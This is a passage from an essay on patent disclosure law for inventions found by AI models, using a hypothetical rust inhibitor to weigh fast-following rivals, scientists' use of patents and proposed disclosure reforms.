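
Trade secrecy pushes the same way. A rival can buy the rust inhibitor and have a laboratory identify K, so the firm needs a patent on K. But the rival can't work out the sulfur rule from one compound, so the firm might do best to patent K and its hundred tested relatives, and keep the rule and any mechanism secret for use in developing its next product. Under the best mode requirement, the firm doesn't have to disclose the rule or the predictor.

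Companies sometimes publish explanations that they leave out of their patents. Insilico left the search for rentosertib out of its compound patent but described it in a paper in *Nature Biotechnology*, as IPKat's *Insilico Medicine* (2025) points out. Patent law didn't require that paper, but scientists and investors value such papers, so part of the pressure to explain comes from them.

### Super-fast followers

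In autumn 2026 some patent lawyers worried that patents teach rivals too much. Quinn (2026), in *Are Super-Fast Followers a Threat to Pharmaceutical Innovation?*, describes competitors who can quickly analyse a published invention and pursue related candidates and patents. A month earlier, Quinn (2026), in *The Patent Disclosure Trap*, warned that AI could weaken the economics of discovering medicines even as it helps to deliver them.

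Compound K shows how a follower might use a disclosure. The firm's application reports all 110 of its test results, including the failures. On the day the application is published, a rival's software adds the results to its training data and searches for working compounds just outside the claim. The firm claims chains of four to ten carbons, but four of its ten compounds with chains of two or three carbons also worked. The rival can therefore try short chains and expect a success in every two or three tests, without having paid for the firm's search.

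Drug companies have more to lose than makers of rust inhibitors, because their applications become public years before they can sell anything. Insilico first filed in February 2019, and its drug still had to go through its final trial seven years later. A competitor could spend those years testing a closely related compound.

The first company can run the same kind of search before it files, using results nobody else has, and claim the neighbouring molecules it finds. Publication also makes it harder for followers to get patents, because their variations must not be obvious in light of what the company wrote. The more the company explains, the less followers can patent, though they can still sell whatever falls outside its claims. Rival drug makers have always read each other's patents, and so far the worry seems to rest more on what faster rivals could do than on medicines that companies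 have dropped because of them.

Firms that fear followers have another reason to disclose less, but leaving out the mechanism would protect them very little. A follower's software mostly needs structures and measurements, and an applicant who wants a broad claim has to disclose many of both.

### Who learns from patents

Several scholars think patents teach very little, which would leave followers little to use. Seymore quotes Mark Lemley, who wrote that scientists "tend to look elsewhere than patents for their learning", and Devlin, who would drop disclosure as a goal of patent policy in some circumstances. Chien, in *Contextualizing Patent Disclosure*, blames legalese and vague language. Seymore adds that nobody peer-reviews patents, that the information is often old by the time it appears, and that some researchers avoid patents because a court may punish them more heavily for infringing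 one they knew about.

Surveys give a more favourable picture. Lisa Larrimore Ouellette surveyed nanotechnology researchers and summarised the results for IPWatchdog (2013), where she also described a 1994 survey of managers in manufacturing companies. Resende Ferreira, Ricetto and colleagues (2022) surveyed chemists in Brazil for *Patents, what are they good for?*. The Scientist's *Tying Up Science* reports a 2004 survey of biomedical researchers by John Walsh and colleagues.

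| Who answered | How many use patents | What they think of them |
|---|---|---|
| 211 nanotechnology researchers | 64% had read patents | 60% of those looking for science found something useful; 38% of readers thought the patents reproducible |
| 421 Brazilian chemists | 42.8% consult them | 92.2% of these find them relevant, but researchers criticise the technical detail |
| US research managers, 1994 | About 50% called them moderately or very important to a recent project | 62% said the same of scientific publications |
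| Academic biomedical scientists, 2004 | 5% regularly check for patents related to their research | Not reported |

The 5 percent figure doesn't necessarily conflict with the others, since a scientist who doesn't check whether someone else owns a technique may still read patents to learn from them. Ouellette's 38 percent is more troubling. About 135 of her 211 respondents had read patents, so only about 51 had read them and thought them reproducible. She and some former colleagues also examined nanotechnology patents and found useful information that was missing from the scientific literature, but many of the patents lacked details they would have needed to repeat the work.

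Only three of the 211 seemed to avoid patents for fear of liability. A commenter on Ouellette's article doubted this finding, arguing that anyone who knew enough law to fear liability would also know not to admit avoiding patents for that reason.

Researchers in chemistry and biotechnology turn to patents for technical information more than people in other fields do. One commenter who worked with small molecules said that a drug's first patent application may disclose hundreds of related compounds, while the papers that follow typically show fewer than twenty. The EPO's *Innovation survey* found that innovators use patent information most in applied research and prototyping and least in fundamental research, as one would expect if patents mainly supply recipes and data.

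None of these figures shows whether readers came to understand why an invention works. Ouellette suggested testing the value of disclosure by asking programmers to implement fictitious software patents that reveal different amounts. A similar experiment could test Seymore's proposal. Researchers could give two groups of chemists the patent on K, include the mechanism in only one group's copy, and count how many compounds each group has to make before finding a new one that works. If the groups did equally well, the case for rewarding such explanations with broader claims would be much weaker.

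### Comparing the reforms

Scholars have proposed several changes to disclosure law, mostly to prevent bad patents. The table shows what each change would add to public knowledge of compound K if the firm claimed K alone.

| Reform | What the public would learn about K | Could the firm comply? |
|---|---|---|
| State that AI was used | That a predictor picked it | Yes |
| Deposit the data behind the model | The measurements the predictor learned from | Only if the vendor agreed |
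| Build before filing | Nothing new, because the firm had already tested K | Yes |
| Examine the evidence more strictly | How far to trust the 90 percent figure | Yes |
| Answer readers' questions | Details missing from the synthesis or the test | Yes |
| Reward an optional explanation | Whether K forms a film or uses up oxygen, if the chemist investigates | Yes |

Ebrahim (2020), in *Professor Tabrez Ebrahim on Artificial Intelligence Inventions*, asks whether inventors should have to disclose their use of AI. He worries about imaginary inventions that look as if a person had made and tested them, which examiners can't be expected to detect. He also worries that others may be unable to repeat what an AI tool did even if the inventor names the tool. He proposes incentives for fuller disclosure, with a data deposit as an alternative.

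A deposit would help others find rust inhibitors more than it would help anyone understand K. A rival could train a predictor on the data and find more inhibitors without learning why they work. The measurements may be more useful, because a corrosion scientist could look through them for patterns the predictor's developers had never considered. But the vendor would probably refuse to give away its main asset so that its customer could patent one molecule.

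A duty to state that AI was used seems easy to meet, but it would tell the public almost nothing about the product. It would mainly help people who study the patent system. Freilich and Rai could not search patents for signs of AI, because companies leave out their use of it, so they had to start from companies that advertise themselves as AI drug developers. Duke Law reports that four of the 135 patents Rai examined from such companies mentioned AI. Rai calls this "Don't ask, don't tell" and thinks the companies fear trouble over human inventorship.

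An applicant who mentions AI may help a challenger argue that no human conceived the invention, so a duty to mention AI would work badly unless that risk were smaller. *AI Is Inventing Molecules* (2026) calls current US inventorship guidance a structural trap and argues that owners of inventions should be able to file without naming an inventor. Companies would then have much less reason to hide how they found a molecule.

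The proposal by Ouellette and colleagues that inventors should build their inventions before filing or else meet stricter disclosure rules has more support. Seymore (2025) also wants a theory of invention without legal fictions, the best known of which treats filing an application as carrying out the invention, even if the applicant has never made anything.

The duty to build would push people who use opaque models to do laboratory work. The stricter alternative would suit an inventor with a well-supported theory, who could explain why an untested product should work. A company with only a predictor's score couldn't give that explanation, so it would have to make the product. This would produce measurements instead of explanations, but other researchers could study the product, whereas they can't do much with a prophetic example. The duty would also slow down inventors who have no laboratory.

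Requiring inventors to build what they patent wouldn't stop untested documents from blocking other people's patents. *The Power of Prophetic Disclosures* (American Legal Blogger, 2026) reports that Agilent, which lost claims on gene-editing technology to an earlier publication, complains that speculative examples can invalidate patents on things that work. That earlier publication contained no data showing that the molecules it described functioned. If courts accepted Agilent's argument, inventors would have more reason to test and explain things that others had only described.

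Other reforms would better enforce the existing duties. *Examining Patent Disclosures* (Ouellette and Reinecke, 2026) compares patent examination with scientific peer review. Examiners and courts focus on whether an invention is new. When they do raise disclosure, they usually object that the applicant has given no support for part of the claim, whereas peer reviewers also find faults in the support itself, such as poor methods or data analysis. The paper attributes the gap to time pressure, limited training and weak incentives. Stanford Law School lists remedies that include bringing in outside experts, using AI to flag doubtful disclosures and allowing more than nine months to challenge a patent's disclosure in the patent office.

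Peer reviewers also ask whether the data support the author's explanation. An examiner who did the same could catch a false rule or a mechanism invented by a chatbot, so this reform would probably have to come before Seymore's reward. Without the reward, stricter checking might lead applicants to explain less, because they would have to defend each explanation.

Masur and Ouellette want to reconcile the disclosure rules with one another. One puzzle they raise is that most patents on devices also cover versions with new parts added later, so nobody could describe the effectively infinite number of versions covered. Solving this puzzle would help courts decide how much an inventor owns, but it would encourage understanding only if courts gave more to inventors who had explained more.

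Ouellette (2012), in *Do Patents Disclose Useful Information?*, suggested a smaller change, requiring patentees to answer good-faith questions from skilled researchers trying to reproduce the invention. The firm would have to say how long it stirred the mixture or how salty the water was. If asked why K works, it could truthfully reply that it didn't know. This reform seems the most worthwhile for inventions that models find, because it puts very little burden on an honest applicant and directly addresses the complaint of the nanotechnologists who couldn't reproduce what they read.

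### The case for the present rule

Defenders of the present rule can point to aspirin, which Bayer patented in 1900. In 1971, John Vane worked out how it relieves pain. Seymore uses the case to show the harm of the delay, since Vane's discovery led to much new research, including on preventing heart attacks and strokes. But nobody could have given Vane's explanation in 1900, because it involves prostaglandins, which scientists had not yet discovered. A duty to explain would have denied Bayer the patent without producing the explanation any sooner. Vane could study aspirin because people had been making and taking it for 70 years.

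The same argument applies to K. Eighteen months after the firm files, any corrosion laboratory can read the structure and the synthesis, and some will be better than the firm at studying surfaces. If the firm had to explain how K works before it could get a patent, it might withhold K until it had an explanation, or sell K without a patent and keep the synthesis secret.

This defence assumes that other people are free to study the invention. Many European countries exempt experiments on a patented invention from infringement. In the United States, the buyer of a patented product may generally use it as they like, so once K is on sale a laboratory can buy a bottle and find out whether it forms a film. Patent owners also rarely sue academic researchers.

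The gap is in products not yet on sale, such as a new antibiotic in early tests. American law exempts work reasonably related to seeking a drug's approval, and in *Merck v. Integra* (2005) the Supreme Court read this to include laboratory research on drugs that fail. A biologist who only wants to know how the antibiotic kills bacteria may not be covered, and would have to ask the patent owner for permission or risk being sued. Seymore's freedom to experiment would protect that biologist, whether or not inventors are willing or able to explain their inventions.
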